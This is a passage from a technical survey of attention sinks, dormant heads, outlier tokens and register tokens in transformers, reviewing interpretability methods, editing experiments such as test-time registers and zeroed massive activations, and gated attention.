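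The OLMo result has a fairly clear cause. To pick 15 percent of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct by attention to the first token, the team had to set the cutoff at 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. So on MMLU, 85 percent of the heads gave the first token less than 8 percent of their attention, and many of the heads above the cutoff may not have been dormant. Other tokens may have served as sinks in these prompts, such as the period that *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* found alongside the first token in an earlier OLMo model. When the team picked heads by output length instead, the cutoffs on three tests stayed between 0.435 and 0.473 times the layer's average.

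Output length is also an imperfect measure of whether a head is active. Sandoval-Segura's team measured it before the matrix W_O, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. A head that adds the same long vector to every token would count as active even though it carries no information about the text. And a head that a model doesn't need for MMLU may still be needed for code, as the head in Llama 2 7B shows.

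### The sink as a gate

In 2026 a different reading of dormant heads appeared, in which the sink works as a volume control. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, start from a sink whose value vector is zero. The head's output (before W_O) then splits into two factors:

$$\sum_{j\neq s}A_{ij}v_j=(1-A_{is})\sum_{j\neq s}\tilde A_{ij}v_j,\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{1-A_{is}}$$

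The sum on the right is what the head would produce if the sink did not exist, and the factor 1 − A_is turns that output up or down. If s_ij is the scaled score of token j for query i, the factor also follows from the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$1-A_{is}=\sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\neq s}e^{s_{ij}}-s_{is}\Big)$$

The logarithm combines the scores of all the other tokens, so the gate opens when their combined score exceeds the sink's. Deleting the sink from an attention map and rescaling the rest keeps the weights à but removes the gate.

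The "MoE" in the title stands for mixture of experts, a design in which a router sets how much each of several subnetworks contributes. Fu and colleagues argue that an attention layer already is one, with the heads as experts and the sinks as routers. As support, they report that setting the first token's value to zero barely reduced performance. The algebra is sound for any such sink. The analogy is looser, because a router weights experts relative to one another, so giving more to one means giving less to the rest, while each head's gate depends only on its own scores.

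They then averaged each head's gate over many tokens and called the result the head's importance. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads had high importance and many had very little, which the team calls head collapse. Two models with other kinds of gates showed the same imbalance. GPT-OSS-20B has a learned sink without a value vector, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B computes an explicit gate for each head. So a model can rely on a minority of its heads without having a sink on the first token.

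Low importance is doubtful evidence that a head is wasted. For an ordinary model, this importance is exactly one minus the average attention to the first token, the score that did badly in Sandoval-Segura's tests. It also averages over queries, so the head that is active for five queries in a hundred would get an importance of 0.064, although the model may depend on it for those five.

Another weakness Fu and colleagues acknowledge is that their gate assumes a single sink. DeepSeek-V4 has a learned sink, but its first token still receives substantial attention, so the gate would have to subtract both weights. Attention to punctuation is harder to subtract because punctuation can gather context from earlier tokens, and its value is then not negligible. Fu and colleagues suggest identifying sinks by high attention and a short value vector, which seems right, but they leave finding all the sinks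 in each head for later work.

### Looking at a head only when it acts

HeadVis, the tool for browsing heads, probably excludes most sinks unintentionally. For its component analysis, it selects the query-key pairs whose contributions to the head's output have the largest norms, then runs separate PCAs on their queries, keys and outputs. A BOS token with a short value vector should rarely be selected, even with an attention weight near one, but sinks with long value vectors would be. This is an inference from the selection rule, not a measurement, as Luger and colleagues do not discuss sinks.

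The selection shows clearly what the head does when it is active, but not how often it is active or how good a match has to be to activate it. For example, the head that links the halves of a split year appeared from its feature pairs to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986. A sink would produce such a cutoff if the scores of later years fell below its own, but nobody has checked whether this is the reason.

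Another head seems to single out a token mainly through competition for attention. Luger's team wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, where one city is actually foreign. In 98 percent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. After subtracting averages, the country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about zero with those of foreign ones. The head apparently lowers the scores of the cities that belong, which leaves the foreign city with the highest score of the five. But the 98 percent figure compares cities only with each other, so it doesn't show how much attention the foreign city gets. A foreign city with 4 percent of the attention would count as a success if each of the others had 1 percent and BOS had the rest.

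The researchers studied single pairs of tokens and acknowledge that logic based on competition among keys "would be invisible to us". Their example is a head that attends to A if it is present and otherwise to B. If B is BOS, this describes the apostrophe head that Barbero and colleagues found in Gemma 7B.

### Replacing heads with smaller units

One head can do several jobs and one job can involve several heads, so some researchers replace the heads with other units. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes several attempts at this, none of which deals with sinks explicitly. The simplest is an SAE trained on the output of an attention layer. A sink with a short value vector barely affects that output directly, so it should do little harm to the SAE's dictionary. But as the team points out, the dictionary can't be used to explain why a head attended where it did.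 It therefore can't show the sink's role as a threshold either.

Multitoken transcoders keep the information about where attention goes. Each feature reads from one token and writes to another, and its attention pattern is a weighted mixture of the original heads' patterns. When every feature was limited to a single head, it took two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. The weights can be negative, so one head's pattern can be subtracted from another's. If two heads both give BOS 90 percent of their attention, the subtraction removes BOS entirely and leaves only the places where the heads differ. A feature's pattern can therefore look free of sinks even when every head behind it is mostly dormant. The transcoders take the heads' patterns directly from the original model, so how those patterns form remains unexplained.

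Jermyn and colleagues tackled that question with "QK diagonalization", which learns matched pairs of query and key features, adds up their scores and puts the sum through a softmax to imitate the head's real attention pattern. The softmax means that the method includes the competition between tokens. The early results were mixed, with about a thousand induction features accounting for nearly all of the reconstruction. A sink can also make the error measure misleading. For the head in the averaging example, a reconstruction that always gives BOS 98 percent of the attention would miss only about 8 percent of the total squared attention weight, yet it would be wrong on every query where the head does something. Scoring the error separately for queries with a low sink weight would expose this.

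Sinks do turn up in low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which He, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Lorsa replaces a whole attention layer with thousands of small heads, each of which can write in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them stand in for the 12 heads of a layer, and only the 64 with the largest activations contribute at any token. The activation of small head h at token i is

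$$z_i^{h}=\sum_j A_{ij}^{h}\,v_j^{h}$$

where each value v is a single number. Among the learned units, He and colleagues found some that simply attend to the start-of-text token, next to others for induction or for counting up from one number to the next.

These sink units probably contribute to the layer's output, unlike a dormant head. A unit that put all its attention on a start token with a value of zero would have an activation of zero and would normally not be among the 64 active units. The units that remain active must read a nonzero value from the start token, most likely a constant that the original layer adds to many tokens. Lorsa may thus distinguish a head that does nothing from a head that adds a fixed vector, even though the two look alike in an attention map. He and colleagues report the sink units as a rediscovery of known behavior and do not explore this possibility. They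 also warn that groups of 64 small heads share the same queries and keys, so the units are not fully independent, and that most units never became active.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits the weight matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into simple parts, which often span several heads. Training looks for parts that the model can do without on a given input, in any combination, even one chosen to do the most damage. The parts of W_Q and W_K that create a sink should therefore count as necessary wherever losing the sink would let unwanted tokens affect the head's output, even though the sink's own contribution is tiny. This makes the method a promising way to study sinks in heads, and it would be easy to test on a model whose sinks are already mapped.

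### Rules for when a feature fires

A written rule for an attention head should state the threshold at which it applies. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the output of every head in the smallest GPT-2 and looked for rules that predict when each feature is active. The most common kind of rule links a token to an earlier one. For example, a feature fires on "then" when "If" came earlier. An absence rule adds an exception, as with a feature that fires at the end of web addresses unless "twitter" appears in the text. The word "twitter" draws attention away, and its value vector lowers the feature's activation. The team confirmed such effects in the first layer by inserting one to four copies of the distracting word, and each added copy lowered the activation further.

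A sink is a distractor that is present in every text. Friedman and colleagues did not measure it, and their prediction rule does not account for it. They predict that a feature is active if any pair of query and key features has a positive score and the key also promotes the feature. But softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, not on whether a score is above zero. Against a sink with a score of 8, a token with a score of 1 gets less than a thousandth of the attention, and the rule would still predict that the feature fires.

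Their rules worked best in the early layers and got worse in later ones, which they suggest may be due to the underlying SAE features. The rules' omission of sinks could also explain the decline. In GPT-2, the first layer's MLP creates the vector behind the sink, so the first layer's heads run before it exists, while in later heads other tokens compete with the sink for attention. An easy test would be to add the sink's score to the rules and check whether predictions improve in later layers.

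The paper mentions sinks once, in connection with counting. One feature in the first layer responds more strongly the more often "games" has appeared. Friedman and colleagues cite earlier theoretical constructions in which a head counts with the help of a start token. If the start token and every copy of the word have the same score, one copy gets half of the attention, two get two thirds and three get three quarters. Without the start token, the copies would always get all of the attention, however many there were, so removing the sink from such a head would delete the count. The paper does not test whether the "games" feature works this way.

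### Matching concepts to heads

In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) look for the heads behind a concept without using attention weights. They represent the concept as a vector v_c, run the model on inputs that contain the concept, and average the cosine similarity between v_c and what each head adds to the residual stream. The heads with the highest averages form the concept's module. For "French" in Gemma 2 2B, the module has five heads, all in the later layers. Multiplying their outputs by −1 cut the share of French answers to French questions from 85 to under 2 percent.

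For images, the team used a ViT and took the concept vector from the classifier's weights for a label such as "tabby cat". They read the heads' outputs only at the CLS token. They considered outlier patches, which can also hold information about the whole image, but rejected them because their positions vary between images. This was sensible, but it only restricts where the outputs are read. A head can still move content from an outlier patch into the CLS token, and the method would attribute that content to the head without showing where it came from.

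Dormant heads pose a separate risk, because cosine similarity ignores length. A head with an output of length 0.02 and a cosine of 0.8 with the concept would outrank one with a length of 2 and a cosine of 0.6, although the first pushes the residual stream toward the concept by only 0.016 and the second by 1.2. A head that always adds the same vector could also score well if that vector points toward the concept. The interventions would reveal a module made up only of heads with almost no output, since flipping it would hardly change the model's output, but they don't show that every head in a module belongs there. Ranking heads by the length of their output along v_c, after subtracting its average over unrelated inputs, would fix both problems.

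## Editing trained models to move or remove the artifacts

Researchers can change a trained model's activations while it runs to test whether the model needs an outlier patch where it appears. Attention maps and probes cannot show this. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) moved outliers to other patches and then out of the image.

### Register neurons

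Jiang and colleagues worked mainly with OpenCLIP-B. They tracked the largest patch norm, averaged over 1,000 images, through the network and saw it jump at the MLP of layer 6. Strong attention from CLS to single patches began right after that.

An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from a token's vector, its activation a_n, and adds that multiple of a fixed vector w_n to the residual stream. Leaving out a constant term,

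$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_n a_n(x)\,w_n$$

A few neurons with very large activations can make a token's vector very long. In layer 6, fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations on the strongest outlier patch. The locations where these neurons were active matched the locations of the outliers almost perfectly.

Some neurons in earlier layers are already active at the same positions, before any outlier has formed. The team finds them in three steps:

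1. Run the model on a set of images and mark every patch with a norm above a cutoff (75 in OpenCLIP-B) as an outlier.
2. For each neuron in the layers up to 5, average its activation over the outlier patches of all images.
3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons. To move an outlier, they take each register neuron's highest activation on any token, copy it to the target token and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. For example, if a neuron has an activation of 40 on one patch of sky and 35 on another, the target gets 40 and both patches of sky get 0. The activations of the neurons in layer 6 then move to the target token without further editing.

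When the team targeted a random patch, that patch got the high norm and the attention from CLS, while all other patches stayed ordinary. The team could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. The same edit on random neurons had little effect, even when the team gave them the register neurons' high activations. So high activation is not enough, and the direction w_n matters too. These controls are strong evidence that the register neurons determine where outliers form.

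The method also worked in DINOv2-L, using 45 neurons from layers up to 17. The team had to look for outliers in the next-to-last layer because the largest norms drop in the last one. That drop very likely explains why Baxevanakis and colleagues saw an attention peak on a patch with an ordinary output norm, so DINOv2-L is no longer a good example of high attention without high norm.

In *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that the search depends on settings and layers chosen by hand for each architecture. They choose the layers automatically, by looking for parts of the network that respond much more strongly to real activations than to random vectors of the same length.

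### Test-time registers

Jiang and colleagues remove the outliers from the image patches by adding one extra token to the input, with all its values set to zero, and making it the target of the edit. This test-time register takes over the high norms and the attention. One register is enough, since spreading the activations over five hardly changed what they contributed to the other tokens (cosine similarity 0.985).

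The table compares models with and without the edit, and includes a DINOv2-L trained with registers. Object discovery is the percentage of images in which a method that uses no labels finds an object. Segmentation is the overlap between the CLS attention map and the object's true outline.

| Test | Model | Unedited | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | DINOv2-L | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
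| Object discovery, VOC 2007 | OpenCLIP | 30.8 | 30.9 | – |
| Segmentation, ImageNet | DINOv2-L | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |
| Segmentation, ImageNet | OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 40.0 | – |
| Classification, ImageNet | DINOv2-L | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Classification, ImageNet | OpenCLIP | 77.4 | 77.5 | – |

The paper's two headline gains come from different models. DINOv2-L gained about 20 points in object discovery and OpenCLIP gained about 5 in segmentation, but each hardly improved on the other task.

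The object discovery method, LOST, partly explains this. It compares the patches' vectors and starts its search from the patch that resembles the fewest others. An outlier in the sky can easily be that patch, and LOST then mistakes a piece of sky for an object. LOST can use query, key or value vectors, and the team reported the best result for each model. In OpenCLIP, the value vectors already filter out much of the background noise, so the edit had little noise left to remove.

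The segmentation scores are harder to interpret. OpenCLIP's overlap rose, but the share of pixels it labeled correctly fell from 76.0 to 74.2 percent. The DINOv2-L with trained registers has clean maps but scored lower than the unedited model. Overlap evidently depends on more than artifacts, so a higher score doesn't prove that a map is more faithful.

For interpreters, the most important result is that the model classified images just as well after the edit removed the bright patches from the map. OpenCLIP-B also kept its accuracy of 71.3 percent on zero-shot classification, where the model matches images to written class names. This test is stricter because no newly trained classifier can compensate for small changes in the vectors.

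Jiang and colleagues made the same edit in the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a VLM, using 100 of about 100,000 neurons. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and the bright background patches disappeared from the language model's attention maps. In one example, the cleaner map showed that the model attended to the wrong person when asked about the man closest to the camera. The team did not pass the register to the language model, which therefore lost whatever the outliers had held. The unchanged score therefore weakens the case that VLMs need the scene summaries that Luo and colleagues found in such tokens, although Luo's team studied a different version of LLaVA.

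In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used test-time registers to improve image generation. Their generator learns to produce the patch vectors of an image encoder, SigLIP 2, which a decoder turns into pixels. Adding a test-time register to the encoder brought the generated images closer to real ones, reducing the distance from 5.89 to 4.63. Ignoring the high-norm tokens during training did not help (6.06). The team concludes that these patches do harm because they lack local information, not because their values are extreme. The training experiment supports this only weakly, because it ignored just 0.1 percent of the tokens.

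A larger SigLIP 2 encoder had two groups of outliers. The first edit removed only one, and the team had to search for register neurons again to remove the other. Researchers who use the method on a new model therefore need to check the norms after editing.

### Replacing the outliers with a constant

When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving the outliers elsewhere, OpenCLIP-B's zero-shot accuracy fell from 71.3 to 55.6 percent. This drop may suggest that the outliers held information about the image that the model needed.

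Another experiment by the same team rules this out. For every attention head, they averaged the test-time register's key and value over 1,000 images. They then set the register neurons to zero and added this fixed pair, k′ and v′, to the head's computation:

$$\text{output}_i=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}\,v'+\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}\,v_j}{e^{q_i\cdot k'/\sqrt d}+\sum_j e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}$$

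Accuracy returned to 71.3 percent, and no token had a high norm in any layer. k′ and v′ are the same for every image, so they cannot hold information about any particular one. OpenCLIP-B can therefore do this task without the image content of the outliers, as long as it has a place to send its surplus attention.

Sun, Chen and colleagues had found the same for trained registers. When they replaced all the registers after every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in four sizes of DINOv2. This is hard to reconcile with Varma and colleagues' experiment, in which averaging two of the four registers in a small DINOv2 drastically changed the model's representation. The two teams may have computed their averages differently.

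These edits help show whether the model uses the information in its outliers, which probing alone does not. In DINOv2-L, Jiang and colleagues could predict an image's ImageNet class with 84.5 percent accuracy from a single outlier, compared with 85.6 percent from the CLS token. The experiments with constants nevertheless suggest that classification hardly depends on this information. If so, Darcet and colleagues are right about what the outliers contain, and Sun, Chen and colleagues are right about what the model uses them for. However, nobody has run all these tests on one model, and a task that depends on lighting or style might give a different result.

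### When other tokens take over

Setting the register neurons to zero prevents outliers from forming. Hiding outliers partway through the network instead causes other patches to replace them, as Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*. In their CLIP model, ViT-L/14, an image usually has two or three high-norm tokens. The team reran the network up to layer 13, hiding these tokens from attention from layer 9 onward. Other patches then developed high norms and drew the attention. When the team hid those as well, more patches took their place, in a roughly fixed order.

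Lu and colleagues attribute this to competition among candidate tokens. In layers 9 and 10, each candidate's value vector tends to point against the other candidates' residual streams, so the candidates suppress one another until a few become sinks. The measured directions fit this explanation. But hiding a sink also frees the attention it received, which could create a new sink even without suppression.

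Deleting the patch token with the highest norm in the middle layers may just produce an artifact somewhere else. If a researcher removes a sink and the output stays the same, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't need a sink, because a substitute may have taken over.

In the final layers, Lu's team could replace the sinks with nearby ordinary tokens without creating new sinks. Given a caption from the COCO dataset, CLIP then ranked the right image first in 37.5 percent of cases, up from 35.3. The sinks are evidently necessary while the model builds up its representation, but not in the final layers.

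Sinks can also move in language models. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B without BOS, the massive activations are on the first period rather than the first token. When BOS is present, they are on BOS instead. This may explain why Peng and colleagues found hardly any sink heads in Mistral-7B after removing BOS. If they counted only attention to the first token, they would have missed a sink on the period.

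### Zeroing massive activations in language models

In the best-known removal experiment, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero in the layer where they first appear. This changes at most four numbers per text, but the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and its average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69 to 37 percent. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm.

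Setting the massive activations to their averages over 100 texts, rather than to zero, left both scores unchanged. The collapse after zeroing therefore shows that the model needs large values in these coordinates, but not that the values contain information about the text. The largest activation averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141, so zero is 18 standard deviations below average. The later layers may fail simply because they never received vectors with these activations set to zero in training.

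The measured damage depends on the test as well as on the edit. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that setting a different set of neurons, the language-specific ones, to zero raised perplexity considerably without a matching drop in task performance.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues on many more models, with the BOS token in place. The table shows some of the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text.

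| Model | Unedited | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing massive activations with their averages did no harm in any of these models, which supports the view that they work as constants. The collapse caused by setting them to zero is much less consistent across models, and the team found no reliable way to predict it. The damage tended to be worst where the activations rise quickly in the first few layers and then stay flat, as in Llama 2 7B. In Falcon-2-11B, where they grow in several steps, zeroing them raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28.

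Falcon-2-11B may have escaped the edit's effect because its later layers restored the activations that the edit had removed. The team zeroed them only where they first appear, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to intervene at every stage in models where the activations build up gradually. Measuring the norms again a few layers after the edit would show whether the activations had returned.

Shi and colleagues improved performance on several tasks with a milder edit, making the direction of the sink token's vector less rigid instead of removing it.

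The damage from removing a token also doesn't show which parts of the model depended on it. When Barbero and colleagues removed BOS from a model trained with it, the prediction error rose sharply. But *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model as a whole can depend on BOS even when many of the heads that attend to it are expendable.

### Removing sinks from diffusion models

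Diffusion models, which refine a whole text or image over many steps, seem to depend less on their sinks than left-to-right language models do. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, 2025) hid the sinks in three diffusion language models, and performance fell only slightly. They suggest that these models are robust because each step fills in only the tokens predicted with the most confidence, and because attention can run in both directions. Some sinks are also short-lived. In LLaDA-8B, one appeared at step 96 and was gone at step 97.

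In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) ran a similar test on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. At every step, they found the token that received the most attention in each head of layer 12 and cut its attention weight to practically zero. They did this for 553 prompts and compared each image with the one the unedited model made from the same random seed. The edit hardly changed how well the images matched their prompts, or two automatic estimates of how much people would like them. In a smaller test on another generator, SDXL, they also found no loss in the match with the prompt.

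The model could produce a good image without the sinks, but hiding them changed which image it produced. In a stricter version of the test, Wu and Summa hid one sink from all heads in the layer. The result differed from the original image by 0.35, on a scale where 0 means the two look identical, compared with 0.05 when they hid a random token. This comparison may exaggerate how much sinks differ from other tokens, because nearly all sinks were text tokens. If the random tokens came from the whole sequence, most were image patches, and hiding an image patch probably changes the image less than hiding a text token.

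Hiding a single sink also leaves other text tokens that could replace it. When Wu and Summa hid 10 or 50 tokens, one of the estimates of human preference fell more when those tokens were sinks than when they were chosen at random. Their results therefore show that no single sink is necessary for a good image, but not that the model could work without any sinks.

Wu and Summa report that the top sink was the first token of the sequence in fewer than 0.2 percent of cases, and they contrast this with language models. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the first token here is almost certainly an image patch. Stable Diffusion 3 joins image and text tokens in one sequence, and the sinks were mostly at positions 4,016 to 4,231, near the start of the text. Wu and Summa did not identify which text tokens were sinks, so the first text token, which is the closest counterpart of BOS, could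 still be a frequent sink.

### What an outlier's location means

If moving an outlier out of the image leaves a model's output unchanged, the output didn't depend on where the outlier was. A bright patch of sky in the CLS map of OpenCLIP or DINOv2-L is therefore not evidence that the model relies on that patch. The key edit in vision-language models supports the same conclusion for most of their image sinks.

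Outliers in these models tend to form in plain areas of the image, so their positions indicate where the background is uniform. In Swin, high-norm tokens cluster on coherent parts of the image, and nobody has shown that moving them leaves the output unchanged.

An outlier's location can also affect the output. Jiang and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs with a misleading word written on an object. CLIP chose the written word over the real object in 50.5 percent of cases. Moving the outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5 percent, about the same as painting over the text (7.6 percent). An outlier therefore wipes out the content of the patch it occupies. This does little harm in a patch of clear sky, but an outlier on a small sign or a distant bird could hide the only relevant patch.

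Moving outliers to random patches can therefore be harmful. Jiang and colleagues measured norms and attention after such moves, but when they tested classification of ordinary photographs, they moved the outliers outside the image instead.

Moving the outliers outside the image can change a model's output on individual images even if its average accuracy stays the same. A model can score 71.3 percent before and after an edit while getting different images right. A researcher interpreting a particular attention map should therefore run the model on that image with and without the test-time register and compare the two outputs.

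## Retraining with register tokens or modified attention

Adding a test-time register requires a search for the neurons that create the outliers. A model that has registers from the start of training doesn't need this search. Darcet and colleagues add them in four steps:

1. Turn the image patches into vectors in the usual way.
2. Append a few extra vectors to the sequence. Their starting values are learned parameters, the same for every image.
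3. Run all the layers. The registers exchange attention with the patches and CLS, so their vectors come to depend on the image.
4. Discard the registers' final vectors and pass on only CLS and the patches.

The training loss never uses the registers' outputs, so training can shape the registers only through other tokens' attention to them. Nothing forces the model to use them. Burtsev and colleagues had added similar memory tokens to translation models in 2020. Adding four registers increases computation by less than 2 percent.

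### Benchmark results

Darcet's team trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 ViTs with and without registers. With registers, none of the models had high-norm patches at the output. In DINOv2, the high norms had moved to the registers.

Registers seem to repair the few patches that would have become outliers and leave the rest almost unchanged. A probe correctly identified the position of 66.3 percent of ordinary patches in a DINOv2 model without registers and 65.8 percent in one with four registers.

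The team trained DINOv2-L with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers and settled on four. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps and gain most of the benefit on tasks that need local detail. Performance on those tasks peaked at an intermediate number of registers, while ImageNet accuracy kept improving as the number grew.

The table shows scores without and with registers. ADE20K tests how well a model labels every pixel, and NYUd tests how well it estimates distances. For NYUd, the score is an error, so lower is better. The last column gives LOST's success rate at object discovery, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

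| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | NYUd error | Object discovery, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Registers improved object discovery far more than any other task, but only in two of the three models. The same pattern held on two other sets of photographs. In OpenCLIP, LOST read the value vectors, which had little noise for registers to remove, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests. The distance estimator reads the patches' output vectors, where OpenCLIP had outliers, and its error fell by 6 percent. Whether registers help thus depends on which vectors a method reads. Even with registers, LOST scored lower on DINOv2 than the 61.9 percent it had reached on the original DINO.

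LOST is scored by comparing its output with boxes that people drew around the objects. A higher score means that the patch vectors separate objects from background more accurately. The score doesn't measure whether the model relies on the object when it classifies the image, which is what readers of attention maps usually want to know.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* checked the ImageNet accuracy of the public DINOv2 models, using the classifiers Meta released with them. Accuracy was higher with registers in all four sizes, rising from 81.15 to 81.65 percent in Small, from 84.33 to 84.71 in Base, from 86.12 to 86.80 in Large and from 86.90 to 87.29 in giant. The replication presents this as confirming Darcet's claim that registers do no harm and sometimes help. But the gains probably don't come from removing outliers, because Small and Base had none and gained about as much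 as giant. The extra tokens may be useful in some other way, or the models may differ by chance, since there is only one model with registers and one without at each size.

Repeated training runs make the effect of registers clearer. Fesser and colleagues trained a ViT-Large on ImageNet with a recent label-free method, LeJEPA, three times without registers and three times with four registers. Average ImageNet accuracy was 69.4 percent without registers and 69.3 percent with them. Overlap rose from 16.6 to 18.7 percent on ADE20K and from 43.8 to 49.9 percent on the VOC 2012 photographs. These gains are larger than the differences between runs. Registers therefore help with local detail, at least in this model, but there is little evidence that they improve classification.

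### What the clean maps leave out

People who read a last-layer attention map from CLS usually assume CLS builds its summary of the image from the patches it attends to. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption. They raise the most serious objection to registers, that the maps look clean but in large models do not show how local information reaches the summary.

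Leaving out the matrix W_O and the attention that CLS pays to itself, the last attention layer adds two sums to CLS:

$$h_{\text{CLS}}=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{patches}}A_j v_j+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}}A_j v_j$$

Registers have no place in the image grid, so the attention map shows only the weights on patches. Lappe and Giese measured how CLS divides its attention between patches and registers in the four public DINOv2 models with registers. In Small and Base, CLS attended mainly to patches. In Large and giant, it gave more attention to the registers, although the balance in giant varied widely from image to image.

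Attention alone does not establish influence, since the registers' value vectors could be short. The researchers therefore computed each sum separately and compared it with the total over many photographs, using a measure called linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

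Each row of X is the full output for one photograph, and the same row of Y is the output from patches alone or from registers alone, after subtracting the averages. The matrix XX^T records how similar each pair of photographs is. CKA is 1 if X and Y give the same similarities for every pair, up to a common scale. In Small and Base, the patches alone matched the full output almost perfectly. This match broke down as the models grew, and in giant the registers alone matched the full output better than the patches did.

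In another test, they trained a classifier on the full output, using one image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then gave it the output from patches alone. The classifier performed poorly in the two larger models. For one photograph in the giant model, the patch sum had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, which means the two were nearly at right angles.

The CKA result is the most convincing of the three, because a constant contribution from the registers could produce the other two. Suppose the registers always add (10, 0), while the patches add (0, 1) for a cat and (0, −1) for a dog. The patch sum has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with the total, even though it contains all the information that distinguishes the two animals. A classifier trained on the totals could also fail when the constant is missing. CKA subtracts the averages first, so the patches would get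 a perfect score in this example.

Removing the registers would not make the assumption hold. Lappe and Giese also studied the DINOv2 models without registers and included the skip connection, which carries a token's vector unchanged from one layer to the next. In the giant model, the carried-over CLS vector was much longer than the vector the patches added in the last layer, and it already closely resembled the final output. In the larger models, the patches alone again matched the full output poorly. The objection is therefore mainly to using the last layer to explain a model when earlier layers have already done most of the computation, and less to the registers.

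The objection also has to be consistent with Sun, Chen and colleagues' finding that DINOv2 classifies images almost as well with its registers replaced by constants. Both findings can be correct if CLS collects the information needed for classification from the patches in earlier layers and the registers hold a copy of it. Repeating the CKA test with the registers fixed at their average values would show whether CLS then draws on the patches instead.

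Fesser and colleagues' measurements support the same conclusion. In DINOv2-g with registers, the registers took over most of the attention that had gone to sinks among the patches and CLS. Most of these register sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, though a smaller group had values of ordinary length. In pretrained ViTs, the team also replaced the values of sinks that had long value vectors. Using a sink's value from another image changed the final patch vectors much less than using an ordinary token's value, so these sinks seem to add mostly the same vector to every image.

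To help fill the gap, maps of the registers' own attention must come from layers before the last, where CLS can still attend to the registers afterward. Darcet's team averaged such maps over many images at the last layer of a DINOv2 model and found, for instance, that one register attended more to the image borders. But the model discards the registers after that layer, so nothing they collect there can affect the output.

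Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers and without the skip connection into CLS. They acknowledge that nobody has tested how much this would reduce performance. Among existing models, last-layer maps are most informative in DINOv2's Small and Base sizes, which had no outliers. Registers therefore clean up the maps mainly in larger models, where the maps are least informative. To find out which patches a large model's output depends on, a researcher has to hide or alter patches and measure how the output changes.

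### Gated attention

Registers give surplus attention a better place to go. A gate removes the need for that place by letting a head switch itself off. Qiu and colleagues proposed such a gate for language models in 2025. As Fesser and colleagues describe it, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 for every coordinate of the head's output and multiplies the two:

$$h_i=W_O\Big(\sigma(W_\theta x_i)\odot\sum_j A_{ij}v_j\Big)$$

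Here σ is the sigmoid function, W_θ is a learned matrix and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If all the gate values are near zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends. A similar gate removed most of the sinks in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' language model.

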